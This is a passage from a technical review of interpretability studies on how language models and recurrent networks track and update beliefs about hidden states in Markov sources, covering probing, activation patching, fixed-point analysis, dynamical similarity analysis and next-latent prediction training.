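As prompts grew longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of exact filtering. The Qwen models improved most consistently. The OLMo models got worse at 1,024 tokens and beyond, and Llama-3.1-8B got much worse at 4,096. Most models also failed on the easiest source, which emits the same token forever. The researchers attributed this to pretraining on natural language and left that source out of the later analysis.

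No algorithm matched the models at every setting and length, and the researchers ruled out only Baum–Welch. Baum–Welch predicted well even from very short contexts, while the models improved gradually. But the researchers gave it the number of hidden states, which was an advantage. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against this version of the algorithm than against the general idea that the models fit an HMM to the prompt.

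Like the models, the finite-window methods improved gradually, except for linear predictors trained by gradient descent on squared error, which never caught up. The spectral method's accuracy tended to fall before it rose, because reliably estimating the frequencies of pairs and triples requires a long prompt.

The algorithm that came closest depended on the source. In what the researchers call the "observation-dominated" setting, each token nearly identifies the hidden state, and past states soon have little effect on the current one. In the "belief-dominated" setting, states last longer and tokens are noisy, so a good predictor has to combine many tokens. If both sources are symmetric, the best linear predictor over the whole past puts 89 percent of its weight on the latest token in the observation-dominated setting and 26 percent in the belief-dominated one.

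In the observation-dominated setting, the linear window, the spectral method and a predictor that used only the latest token all converged on exact filtering by 1,024 tokens. In the belief-dominated setting, the language model's predictions matched the linear window's after 64 tokens, while the spectral method and the latest-token predictor still lagged behind at 4,096.

### Reading the belief and replacing it

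The researchers examined the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. They reduced each activation vector to its leading principal components and fitted a ridge regression to those. This helps avoid the problem that Emneby and colleagues found with least-squares probes, which can rely on directions along which the activations hardly vary.

For a three-state source, the belief fractal was visible but noisy in the activations at layer 20 after 2,048 tokens. Nine components gave a good fit in the earliest and latest layers. With 243 components, the fit was nearly perfect from layer 1 onwards (counting from 0).

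Much of this early success is probably due to the regression. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each source, so the regression could learn how that source's tokens relate to its hidden states. The activations only had to contain a usable record of recent tokens, and an earlier control showed that even an untrained transformer's activations contain one.

To find out whether the model uses the belief, the researchers took 1,024 pairs of sequences that led to different most likely states. They ran the model on one sequence of each pair and used activations from the other to alter the residual stream at the last position, in one layer at a time. They tried three kinds of patch:

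- The full patch replaces the whole vector of 2,048 numbers.
- The component patch replaces only the leading components, usually eight.
- The probe patch makes the smallest change that causes the probe to read the other sequence's belief. A belief about four states has three free numbers, so this change has at most three dimensions.

A patch succeeded if the model's most likely next token became the one that the other sequence's belief predicts. In the later layers, all three kinds of patch succeeded. The probe patch is the most informative, because a full patch in the last layer just gives the model the vector it would have had on the other sequence.

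In the belief-dominated setting, none of the patches worked in layers 0 to 2, even though the probe decoded the belief well there. The researchers conclude that the later layers bypass this early information. Attention likely makes this possible, because the patch changed only one position and later layers could still use the original tokens at all the others. In this setting, those earlier tokens provide most of the evidence about the state. Li, Zheng and colleagues saw a similar repair when they swapped beliefs in a transformer.

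With OLMo-2-1B, the probe again read the exact belief well, but patching failed throughout, even when the researchers replaced the whole vector. Later layers undoing the change can't fully explain this, because patching also failed at the last layer. After a full patch there, the model must give the same prediction it would have given on the other sequence. If that prediction doesn't match the belief's prediction, the model wasn't using the belief well even before the patch. OLMo's poor accuracy on long prompts also suggests that its output didn't follow the belief, even though the regression could find the belief in its activations.

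### Does the belief pass from one position to the next?

Another set of patches bears more directly on updating. The researchers replaced whole vectors at one or more neighbouring positions in Qwen-3-1.7B with those from another sequence, then checked the prediction at the last position. Replacing the last position alone was almost enough to transfer the other sequence's prediction. When they left the last position unchanged, replacing only the one before it had very little effect, but replacing the four to six before it was often enough to transfer the prediction, especially in later layers and with noisy tokens.

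If the model took a finished belief from the previous position and updated it with the latest token, replacing the previous position's vector should transfer the belief at some layer. The replacement had almost no effect at any layer. This counts against one-step updating, although the model keeping copies of the belief at several positions could also explain it. The results fit better with a model that gathers evidence from several recent positions at once. They don't show whether each of those positions supplies only its own token or a partial summary of the tokens before it.

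### Which quantities steer the model

The researchers also probed for and patched the quantities that the other algorithms compute. The prediction based on the latest token alone was easy to decode in both settings. Patching it had almost no effect in the belief-dominated setting, but in the observation-dominated setting it worked nearly as well as patching the exact belief.

The linear predictor with a four-token window had the strongest effect across both settings. In the belief-dominated setting it clearly outperformed the spectral method and the predictor that used only the latest token. In the observation-dominated setting all three had strong effects.

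These patching results are weaker evidence about the model's algorithm than they may seem. The researchers scored each patch by whether the model's output then matched the prediction of the algorithm being tested, which favors algorithms whose predictions already resemble the model's. For a finite-window predictor, the patched quantity is just its next-token prediction, and patching works best in the late layers, which already encode the output tokens. Changing a prediction there, shortly before the model outputs it, doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

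The matrices $W_j$, which the model would have to learn from the prompt, would be better evidence of the algorithm. The researchers decoded them with small errors in the early and late layers. But sequences from the same source all lead to similar matrices, so a probe that always gave the average matrix would also have a small error. The researchers also report only probing results for the matrices, not patching results.

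### A one-layer network with a short window

The group trained a much smaller network, which is easier to examine closely, on a single three-state, three-token source. One layer with one attention head was enough, and the head attended mostly to the last six tokens.

The researchers fitted a probe $R$ that reads the last $n$ tokens from the vector after attention, then calculated the best linear map $W_{\text{th}}$ from those tokens to the next-token prediction. If the network makes its predictions by applying such a map to the last $n$ tokens, applying $R$ and then $W_{\text{th}}$ should give nearly the same result as the network's own map from activations to output. The two maps were almost identical for a window of eight tokens, and the difference stopped shrinking at about six. The researchers describe this as recovering the finite-window predictor almost exactly.

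According to an appendix, the network isn't linear throughout. After attention, its activations have a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 with the linear predictor's features, compared with about 0.76 for the table's features. At the output, the table matches almost perfectly, while the linear predictor's similarity drops to about 0.97 for longer windows.

The feed-forward layer can produce this change by counting, for each possible string of $n$ tokens, how many of the last $n$ tokens match, then subtracting $n-1$ and setting any negative value to zero. The result is 1 for the string that just occurred and 0 for every other string, which is what a lookup table needs. The group proves that this construction works but doesn't show that the trained weights use it.

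The near-perfect match at the output doesn't prove that the network ignores older tokens. Before the comparison, the researchers averaged the network's outputs over all contexts with the same last $n$ tokens. This removes most of the influence of earlier tokens, so an exact Bayesian filter would also come close to the table. The attention pattern is better evidence for a short window, as is the finding that windows longer than about six tokens brought little improvement.

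### Finite windows and the constrained update

These results fit well with Piotrowski and colleagues' account of one-layer networks trained on Mess3. In both accounts, attention adds up separate contributions from past tokens and the feed-forward layer corrects the result. The constrained update has the same form as the linear predictor, except that its sum has no cut-off.

Piotrowski and colleagues and the Cornell group disagree about what the sum approximates. Piotrowski and colleagues say it approximates the belief about the hidden state, with weights determined by the source's transition matrix. The Cornell group says it approximates the next-token prediction, with whatever weights best predict that token. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in Mess3 because each belief has its own next-token prediction. Some of the Cornell group's sources have four states and only two tokens, so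 many different beliefs share a next-token prediction. A one-layer network trained on one of these sources would allow a clearer test, since the sum would need to distinguish those beliefs only if it approximates the belief.

The weights can also help to tell the accounts apart. For a symmetric source with the same entropies as the one used for the small network, the constrained update multiplies a token's weight by about 0.91 per step, which would give 56 percent of the total weight to tokens more than six steps back. The best linear predictor multiplies the weight by about 0.74 per step and gives those tokens only 16 percent. Attention that falls mostly on the last six tokens is closer to the linear predictor's pattern. But this source has $\alpha$ near 0.7, and Piotrowski and colleagues had already found that their predictions were less accurate for $\alpha$ above 0.6.

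When the Cornell group raised the entropy of the transitions, attention reached further back. The appendix attributes this to the source forgetting more slowly at higher entropy, but according to the main text, higher entropy makes the source forget faster. If the main text is right, both accounts predict that attention would reach less far back, so either the appendix has the settings reversed or the network does something that neither account explains.

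### How far the conclusion reaches

The Cornell group concludes that language models don't perform "statistically optimal, iterative inference". They think the models learn approximations that resemble gradient descent and use a limited window of tokens, even when older tokens would improve the predictions. In the belief-dominated setting, the best linear predictor would give about 30 percent of its weight to tokens before the last four, so using only a four-token window would make predictions noticeably worse.

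The claim about iteration has the best support, since replacing the previous position had so little effect. The length of the models' window is less certain, because the main patching experiments used a linear predictor with a fixed window of four. The comparison with gradient descent has the least support. The group proves that a transformer could do gradient descent on these features, but the weights they probed for came from ridge regression, which solves for the best values directly.

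The researchers note that they used only artificial sources with small alphabets, that linear probes can miss non-linear or widely distributed representations, and that they studied whole layers instead of circuits. They repeated the probing and full patches on Qwen-3-4B and got similar results. The 12 models have at most 8 billion parameters each, and much larger models could work differently.

### Llama 3.2 when the source changes

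In the experiment mentioned earlier, Sarfati and colleagues also looked at how Llama-3.2-1B's beliefs change as it reads numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the true distribution. That is too few numbers to trace a smooth bell curve, so the model seems to have started with a bias toward normal distributions.

The activations formed one curve as the mean varied and another as the spread varied. Sarfati and colleagues call such curves belief manifolds. Linear probes, one for each of nine means, could tell the means apart with 87 percent accuracy in the first layer and 99 percent in the last. But each probe worked only near its own part of the curve, so a single direction describes the model's belief about the mean poorly.

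They then drew 1,000 numbers from a distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, and switched to one with mean 700 and the same standard deviation. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to 700, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 numbers to return to its earlier level. The activations changed similarly. They left the curve for that standard deviation and passed through a region of greater uncertainty before settling near the new mean.

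Sarfati and colleagues compared this with a Bayesian observer who assumes that the source never changes and therefore gives all the numbers equal weight. After 300 numbers from the new distribution, this observer would still predict a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of about 196. The model adapted much faster, so it doesn't behave like this observer.

But a Bayesian observer that expects changes would adapt even faster. Suppose it knows both distributions and expects a switch about once in a thousand numbers. A 700 is about 3,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, so the first 700 raises the odds of a switch to about 3 to 1, and a second to roughly 9,000 to 1. The experiment therefore rules out Bayesian updating only under one set of assumptions about the source.

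A predictor that uses the mean and standard deviation of a window of recent numbers also adjusts its mean faster than its spread, so this difference in speed doesn't identify the method either. When 95 percent of the window comes from the new distribution, the predictor gives a mean of 680, which is nearly right, but a standard deviation of 133, which is a third too large.

The best evidence against a simple fixed window comes from a longer test, in which ten blocks of 1,000 numbers alternated between two distributions. The model adapted faster after later switches than after earlier ones, and its activations took a more direct path. A predictor with fixed weights on recent numbers would respond to every switch in the same way. Sarfati and colleagues call this early evidence that the model had begun to learn the pattern of switching.

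This study records the order in which the model passes through its beliefs, which a plot of the curves alone would not show. It doesn't explain how the model moves from one belief to the next. The steering experiments changed the current prediction but didn't follow a changed belief through later numbers, so they don't show whether the model would have updated from it.

### Searching ordinary text for belief triangles

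Ordinary text has no known hidden states to test against. Matthew Levinson's *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, the search for simplices mentioned earlier, studied Gemma-2-9B.

Levinson began with 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in layer 20. He grouped features whose directions lie within the same few dimensions and looked for groups whose combined activity fills a triangle or a higher-dimensional simplex. On a toy model with five known components, the method recovered all of them without labels, with an $R^2$ between 0.31 and 0.89. In Gemma it produced 13 candidates. For comparison, he made random groups of features, and three passed the same geometric screening.

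The main test is whether an activation's full position in the simplex predicts the next token better than any single feature does. It should if the corners stand for hidden states and the position is a belief about them. Levinson ran this comparison on 50 tokens, first for positions near the corners and then for those in the interior. Five candidates passed in at least one region, and two passed in both. None of the random groups passed.

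He treats this five-to-zero result as his central finding, but three random groups are too few for a strong comparison. If random groups were as likely to pass as the candidates, all five passes would fall among the 13 candidates about 29 percent of the time. The very small p-values for individual groups are also hard to interpret, because they are calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, even though the tokens' probabilities come from the same predictions.

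Levinson then tried to steer the model from one corner to another and had a second language model judge whether the resulting text fitted the new corner. Only one group passed both the prediction and steering tests. Its corners seemed to correspond to grammatical third, first and second person. That group had the highest steering score, 0.419, but one of the random groups reached 0.358.

Even this group is a doubtful example of a belief. It passed the prediction test only near the corners, where one state clearly dominates. In the interior, where a belief would be spread across several states, a single feature predicted better. The judge also couldn't recognise text from the second-person corner, although most of the near-corner examples were close to it. The four groups that passed the prediction test in the interior weren't given the steering test, because their corners lacked labels that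 the judge could recognise reliably.

Levinson presents the results as preliminary and doesn't claim to have shown that the model tracks hidden states. The search also analyzes each activation separately, so it doesn't provide evidence about updating. A follow-up could trace how the position moves from token to token within a document, but without a known source there would be no correct movement to compare it with.

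### Traces of the transitions in a planted variable

The correct movement is known in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, where the planted variable moves around a ring of eight states. The study also averaged the trained network's activations over all the tokens from each state to examine how the network represents the states themselves.

These eight averages lay on a ring in the correct order. However, activations just after a switch still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this overlap alone could produce the ordered ring. The experimenter therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of each document before the first switch.

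The ring was no longer visible in the two leading components, but a weaker one remained in other directions. In one layer, it accounted for 38 percent of the variation among the averages, while the mean over all possible orders of the states was 29 percent. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519. In the control network, whose training text had no ring structure, the true order fitted no better than a typical one.

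The arrangement of the states therefore reflects which state can follow which. A network needs this information to shift probability from a state to its neighbours when it updates its belief, but the study didn't test whether the network uses the ring to do so.

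## Networks with an explicit step from one state to the next

The transformers described so far have no built-in function that takes a belief and a token and returns the next belief. A recurrent network does have a function of this kind, which it learns in training and applies at every step, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h$ is its hidden state and $x$ is its input. A transformer can acquire one if researchers train it alongside a small second network that predicts its next activation. In both cases an experimenter can give the function any state, including one that no context would produce, and observe the next state it returns.

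An explicit function from one state to the next makes the transitions much easier to study, but it doesn't guarantee good inference. The LSTM in the wind-tunnel comparison had one and tracked beliefs poorly.

### States that stay put

The usual first step with a recurrent network is fixed-point analysis, which Sussillo and Barak (2012) introduced as a general method in *Opening the Black Box*. It looks for states that the update $F$ leaves unchanged, so that $h^* = F(h^*, x)$. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a procedure that holds the input $x$ constant, usually at zero. The search starts from many states that the network visits, 10,000 in that study, and adjusts each one until applying $F$ barely changes it.

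Close to a fixed point $h^*$, each step approximately multiplies the deviation from $h^*$ by the matrix of derivatives of $F$. Deviations shrink along directions whose eigenvalues have magnitude below 1 and grow along directions whose eigenvalues have magnitude above 1. A complex pair of eigenvalues makes the state circle the fixed point. The journal version, *Opening the black box* (2013), applies the method to three trained networks. One is a "3-bit flip-flop", which has to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative. Such networks have eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered pulses.

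The ideal observers of Mess3 and rotated Mess3 show what this analysis could reveal about belief updates. They always receive a token, so they have no zero input, but we can hold the token at 0 instead. At $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the Mess3 observer then has one fixed point, the belief (0.818, 0.091, 0.091). The eigenvalues of the update linearized there are the two smaller eigenvalues of $T^{(0)}$ divided by the largest, 0.15/0.44 and 0.11/0.44, or about 0.34 and 0.25. Both are positive and below 1, so a belief near the fixed point converges to it without oscillating or spiraling.

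For rotated Mess3, the fixed point is about (0.514, 0.284, 0.201), and the eigenvalues are a complex pair of size 0.51. With each token, the deviation from the fixed point roughly halves and rotates by about a third of a turn. The probability of S0 therefore goes from 0.600 to 0.513, 0.492 and 0.526 as the 0s continue, while in Mess3 it climbs steadily. The two sources have the same fractal, but fixed-point analysis easily distinguishes them. These eigenvalues would be the same even if a recurrent network stored its beliefs in different coordinates, as long as the change of coordinates was smooth.

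The analysis could distinguish two ways of computing the same beliefs. As described earlier, a predictor for rotated Mess3 can either rotate its belief at each step or recode the tokens by position and apply ordinary Mess3 inference. A recurrent network using the second method would have to count its position modulo 3. If it received the same token at every step, its hidden state would end up cycling through three states, even though the belief it encoded approached a single point.

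However, fixed points give only a partial description. A fixed point and the linear approximation around it supply six numbers, but specifying one token's update in a three-state source takes eight. The analysis also misses the fractal, which comes from switching between the three tokens' maps, because each map has only one attracting point. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) adds two general objections. Researchers choose more or less subjectively how slowly a state must move to count as a fixed point, and a linear approximation holds only near a fixed point, so it can't describe movement from one to another.

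### Sudden switches from continuous motion

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, studied networks that fixed points do very little to explain. They asked how a recurrent network, whose state varies continuously, could imitate a source that jumps between discrete states.

Torre and colleagues' networks generate sequences and don't infer beliefs. At each step the network receives a vector of random noise, updates its hidden state and produces scores for three possible outputs, one of which is drawn at random. It never receives a token from the source. Its hidden state therefore serves the same function as the source's hidden state and doesn't have to represent an observer's uncertainty about that state. The noise carries no evidence to infer anything from, although Torre and colleagues describe the process as "structured,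 probabilistic inference".

Because the outputs are random, they can't be compared with a target one by one. Torre and colleagues instead trained the networks by comparing batches of generated sequences with batches of real ones. They used the Sinkhorn divergence, which measures how far the sequences in one batch would have to move to match the other. The real sequences came from chains of two to five states, a fully connected source with three states and a ring of four states. The networks they analysed in detail had 150 hidden units and received 100 noise values at each step.

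Without noise, every network settled to a single fixed point from any starting state, rather than having a separate fixed point for each hidden state of the source. With noise, the network's hidden state moved around a closed loop, always in the same direction, and the loop's radius grew with the noise variance.

In the network trained on the two-state source, the movement around the loop had three phases:

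- In a *cluster*, the state drifted slowly and the same output stayed the most likely one, typically for more than eight further steps.
- In a *kick-zone*, just beyond the cluster, the state became unstable in a few directions, and noise could push it onwards.
- In a *transition*, the state moved to the other cluster within about two steps, almost regardless of any further noise.

The output probabilities changed sharply during the transition, so the continuous motion looked like a jump.

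Six "kick neurons" triggered these switches, three for each direction. Each neuron in the network passes on a signal only when its total input is positive. The input to the kick neurons was strongly negative inside a cluster and close to zero in the kick-zone, where a little noise could turn them on. The three neurons in a group excited one another and inhibited the opposite group, which made the switch fast once it began. Two larger groups, totaling about 70 neurons, accumulated the noise and passed it to the kick neurons.

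Torre and colleagues tested this circuit by intervening on it. When they silenced the kick neurons, or cut off the noise reaching them through the larger groups, the state stayed in its cluster. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the opposite cluster. The same changes to other neurons left the switching intact. The researchers could follow each intervention for 60 steps because, unlike in a transformer, everything that passes from one step to the next goes through the hidden state.

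The same pattern appeared with more complicated sources. Networks trained on the fully connected source and the ring had several loops, each joining a pair of clusters. But with longer chains, the network didn't form more clusters. It kept its loop and changed how the loop's position determined the output probabilities, so counting clusters would give the wrong number of hidden states for these chains.

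It's less clear how faithfully the networks reproduce the timing of the switches. The two-state source switches with probability 0.05 at every step, however long it has been in its current state. It stays in a state for 20 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 19.5. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, which suggests that the time it spends in each state varies less. Three of their four measures of accuracy depend only on single outputs or pairs of successive outputs, so they wouldn't detect this difference. The fourth compares whole sequences, and it showed a close match.

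This is one of the most complete accounts of a learned step from one state to the next, and extracting it took a lot of work. Torre and colleagues found the loop by running the network with noise and tracking its state. The loop was not apparent from the network's single fixed point or its 22,500 recurrent weights, even though all the weights were available from the start.

### Comparing motion instead of shape

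Another approach compares two networks' dynamics without first explaining how either network works. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) for this purpose. DSA is meant to detect whether two systems' states change over time in the same way, whether or not those states form similar shapes.

DSA begins by recording each system's states over time and stacking every state together with a number of earlier ones. In a rich enough description of this kind, even nonlinear motion becomes approximately linear, so one matrix can approximate the step from each moment to the next. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two systems' matrices, the distance between them is

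$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C}\,\lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1}\rVert_F,$$

where $C$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is zero if one matrix becomes the other after a rotation or reflection of the coordinates.

One test used the three simulated systems mentioned earlier, which follow the same average path but make decisions from incoming evidence in different ways. The first has two stable states and is driven towards one of them, the second keeps a running total, and the third keeps a total that leaks away. Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 networks of each kind with noise. A standard comparison of shapes did not distinguish the three kinds, but a simple classifier using DSA distances identified them almost perfectly, because each system responds differently when noise pushes it off the average path.

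In the opposite test, they trained 240 recurrent networks with several architectures on the 3-bit flip-flop task. The shapes of the networks' states differed by architecture, but their DSA distances were close to zero, as expected for networks that all solve the task with the same eight fixed points. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* also found that shape and motion can vary separately. The four factors that affected how much networks differed in their dynamics did not constrain differences in their representations in the same way.

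For belief states, DSA gives the right answer in one case and the wrong answer in another. Averaged over the possible next tokens, the Mess3 observer's next belief is exactly $\eta T$, so the belief's deviation from the centre shrinks to 0.55 of its size. In rotated Mess3, the deviation shrinks by the same factor and also turns by a third of a circle. The matrices for these two updates are 2.09 apart on the angular version of the DSA scale, which runs from 0 to about 3.14. DSA therefore detects a difference in motion that is not visible in the fractal.

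Observers of two ordinary Mess3 sources with $x = 0.15$, one with $\alpha = 0.6$ and the other with $\alpha = 0.5$, hold different beliefs after a first 0: (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Their updates differ for every token, but the average step multiplies deviations by 0.55 in both cases, so DSA would give a distance of zero with unlimited data. Stacking earlier beliefs wouldn't help, because they don't improve the prediction of the next belief once the current one is known.

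The method averages over the tokens. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues identified this limitation of the original DSA, which doesn't account for how inputs affect the dynamics. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version that separates a system's own motion from the effect of its inputs. That would help here, although a model that simply adds an input term can't represent the exact Bayesian update, as noted earlier.

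There is also a problem with restricting $C$ to rotations and reflections. Two systems do the same thing in different coordinates if relabelling a state and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then relabelling. Mathematicians call such systems conjugate. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

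are conjugate, since skewing the axes turns one into the other, but no rotation does. DSA would report a difference between them. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, show that errors also occur in the other direction, because two systems that aren't conjugate can have matrices that match after a rotation. They conclude that neither a small nor a large DSA distance settles whether two systems perform the same computation.

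Their alternative allows only matrices that come from an actual relabelling of states. They tested it on ten versions of a simple equation, $x \mapsto kx(1-x)$, some of them disguised by a smooth change of coordinates. The new method recognised the disguised versions, which DSA failed to do. But they had given their method a family of relabellings that included the right one, and an experimenter studying a trained network wouldn't normally know which family to try.

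Ostrow and colleagues suggest that DSA could also be applied to transformers. It would compare sequences of activations at successive positions, which is useful for studying transitions. But the fitted matrix would describe a step from one position's activations to the next that a transformer doesn't perform.

### Why good predictions don't require a consistent state

Teoh and colleagues change the training so that a transformer's activations follow a learned map from one state to the next. They build on *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), which proved that a network can predict every next token perfectly even if its final activation is not a belief state. That paper uses "belief state" for any vector that contains everything the past reveals about the whole future, whether or not it is a list of probabilities.

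Their example has only two possible sequences, ACA and BCB, which are equally likely. The second letter is always C, so a network can have the same final activation after A as after B and still predict the C with certainty. To predict the third letter, it uses attention to retrieve the first. Its predictions are perfect throughout, even though its final activation after the first letter doesn't contain information about how the sequence ends.

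Teoh and colleagues give the same explanation for transformers in general. Attention lets the network look up earlier tokens at any position, so next-token training puts no pressure on it to compress the past into a single state at each position.

### Training for predictable transitions

Next-latent prediction adds a small network that tries to predict the transformer's next final-layer activation from the current one and the next token:

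$$\hat h_{t+1} = h_t + f_\psi(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

Here $f_\psi$ is a feed-forward network with three layers. When it looks one step ahead, the whole training loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L ={}& \mathcal L_{\text{next-token}} + \lambda_h\,\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{SmoothL1}(\operatorname{sg}[h_{t+1}],\,\hat h_{t+1})\big]\\ &+ \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid \operatorname{sg}[h_{t+1}])\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+1})\big)\big].\end{aligned}$$

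The first term is the usual one. The second penalises the distance between the predicted and actual activations. This penalty grows roughly with the square of the error when the error is small, and more slowly when it is large. The third compares the token probabilities that the two activations produce. The operator sg, or "stop-gradient", makes training treat $h_{t+1}$ as a fixed target. This discourages training from making all the activations alike, which would make them easy to predict. For longer predictions, the map runs on its own output for several steps, and the loss averages the errors.

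This rules out the shortcut for ACA and BCB. The activations after AC and BC have to differ because the next letters differ. But if the activations after A and B were identical, the map would start from the same vector and the same token C in both cases, so it would give the same result. The network can therefore remove the error only if its activations after A and B differ from the start.

The general proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. The activation before the last token has to contain all the information relevant to that token, or the prediction could be improved. If the activation at position $t+1$ is a belief state, then $h_t$ is one too, because $h_t$ determines the probabilities of the next token, and for each possible token the map gives $h_{t+1}$, which determines the probabilities of everything after it. Predicting one step ahead is enough for the proof, and Teoh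 and colleagues use longer predictions only to give the network more to learn from.

In Mess3, different beliefs always imply different predictions about the future, so if both conditions held exactly, the learned map would have to agree with Bayes' rule at every belief the network reached, whatever coordinates it used. Finding the fractal would support only a much weaker conclusion.

The theorem still allows an activation to store the entire context along with the current prediction. Such an activation would meet both conditions, since the map could just add each new token to the record, although the limited size of the activation and the map makes this difficult for long contexts. Nor does the theorem determine which of the two ways of tracking rotated Mess3 a network uses, since both would allow a perfectly consistent map. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and gives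 no bound on the errors of a network that only comes close.

The random-random-XOR source would make a good test, since Shai and colleagues couldn't find its belief geometry in their transformer's last layer. With the extra loss, the last layer should have to distinguish beliefs that predict the same next token, for the same reason it has to distinguish A from B.

### Results on the main benchmarks

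Teoh and colleagues compared their method with ordinary next-token training and with multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict several future tokens but doesn't require one activation to follow from another. In the table, their method and multi-token prediction both predict up to eight steps ahead on the first two tasks and two steps ahead on language.

| Test | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
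|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan: valid routes | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Manhattan: valid routes despite detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Manhattan: same continuation from the same place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Countdown: problems solved | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Language: average accuracy | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |

In the Manhattan task, the networks learned from random taxi routes written as lists of turns. All of them chose legal turns 100 percent of the time when following routes like those in training, so next-token accuracy couldn't separate them. The third row, which is the most relevant to transitions, measures how often a network continues in the same way after two different routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a correct map of the city would always do so. Next-latent prediction raised the figure from 65 to 71 percent, still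 well short of 100.

The activations also became more compact, with their effective number of dimensions falling from 160 to 53. But multi-token prediction, which does not guarantee a belief state, reduced it to 58 and did equally well on detours. Much of the improvement on this task may therefore come from predicting further ahead.

In Countdown, the network must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The extra loss made the most difference when the methods predicted only one step ahead. With it, the network solved 54.8 percent of the problems, compared with 39.2 percent for multi-token prediction. Most of the gain came from predicting activations. The network solved 50.7 percent with only that term of the extra loss and 38.2 percent with only the comparison of token probabilities.

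In the third task, Path-Star, the network receives a graph in which several paths leave a central point, and it must produce the path to a named end. Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to pick a path at random. Networks trained with next-latent prediction solved close to 100 percent of the problems for all three graph sizes.

Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The gain in accuracy was small and inconsistent across tests, and the model became slightly worse at predicting the next token on its training data (a perplexity of 10.88 instead of 10.52, where lower is better). But the map was useful for generating text, because it can run on its own to draft several tokens, which the full transformer then checks all at once. On Wikipedia text the transformer accepted an average of 4.6 drafted tokens at a time, although training had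 covered only two steps. Drafting made generation up to 3.3 times faster. So the map stays reasonably accurate over several steps in ordinary text, at least for predicting the next tokens.

### The map and the transformer can come apart

Another experiment shows that the transformer and the map don't compute states in the same way. Teoh and colleagues used a version of the permutation task described earlier that uses the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 moves, then tested them on sequences of 36.

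The transformer failed beyond 12 moves, with or without the extra loss. Even a transformer trained in the ordinary way on 36-move sequences couldn't learn the task at that length. But the small map, given the transformer's activation after the first move and then run by itself, was more than 95 percent accurate at 36 moves. It was trained only on single steps between the transformer's activations, and had 2.6 million parameters compared with the transformer's 6.4 million.

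The map had evidently learned a rule that works at any step, while the transformer had some other method that stopped working on sequences longer than those in training. Within the training length, the two gave similar states. Their methods can differ because the transformer never uses the map. The extra loss trains the transformer to produce activations that the map can predict, but the transformer still computes each one from the whole context, through its layers. It might combine the moves in pairs, for instance, while the map applies them one at a time.

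A good fit between the map and the activations is therefore evidence about the transitions, not about the mechanism. The same is true of maps that researchers fit after training, although here the training has also changed the activations to suit the map. Teoh and colleagues suggest fine-tuning existing models in the same way, but this would replace a model's representations with more predictable ones, so it wouldn't explain how the original model worked.

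They also say they haven't studied the structure of the representations their method produces. The map is a neural network, with millions of parameters in the permutation task, and would need its own analysis. Mess3 would be a convenient place to start, because the fixed points and eigenvalues of a correct map are already known.
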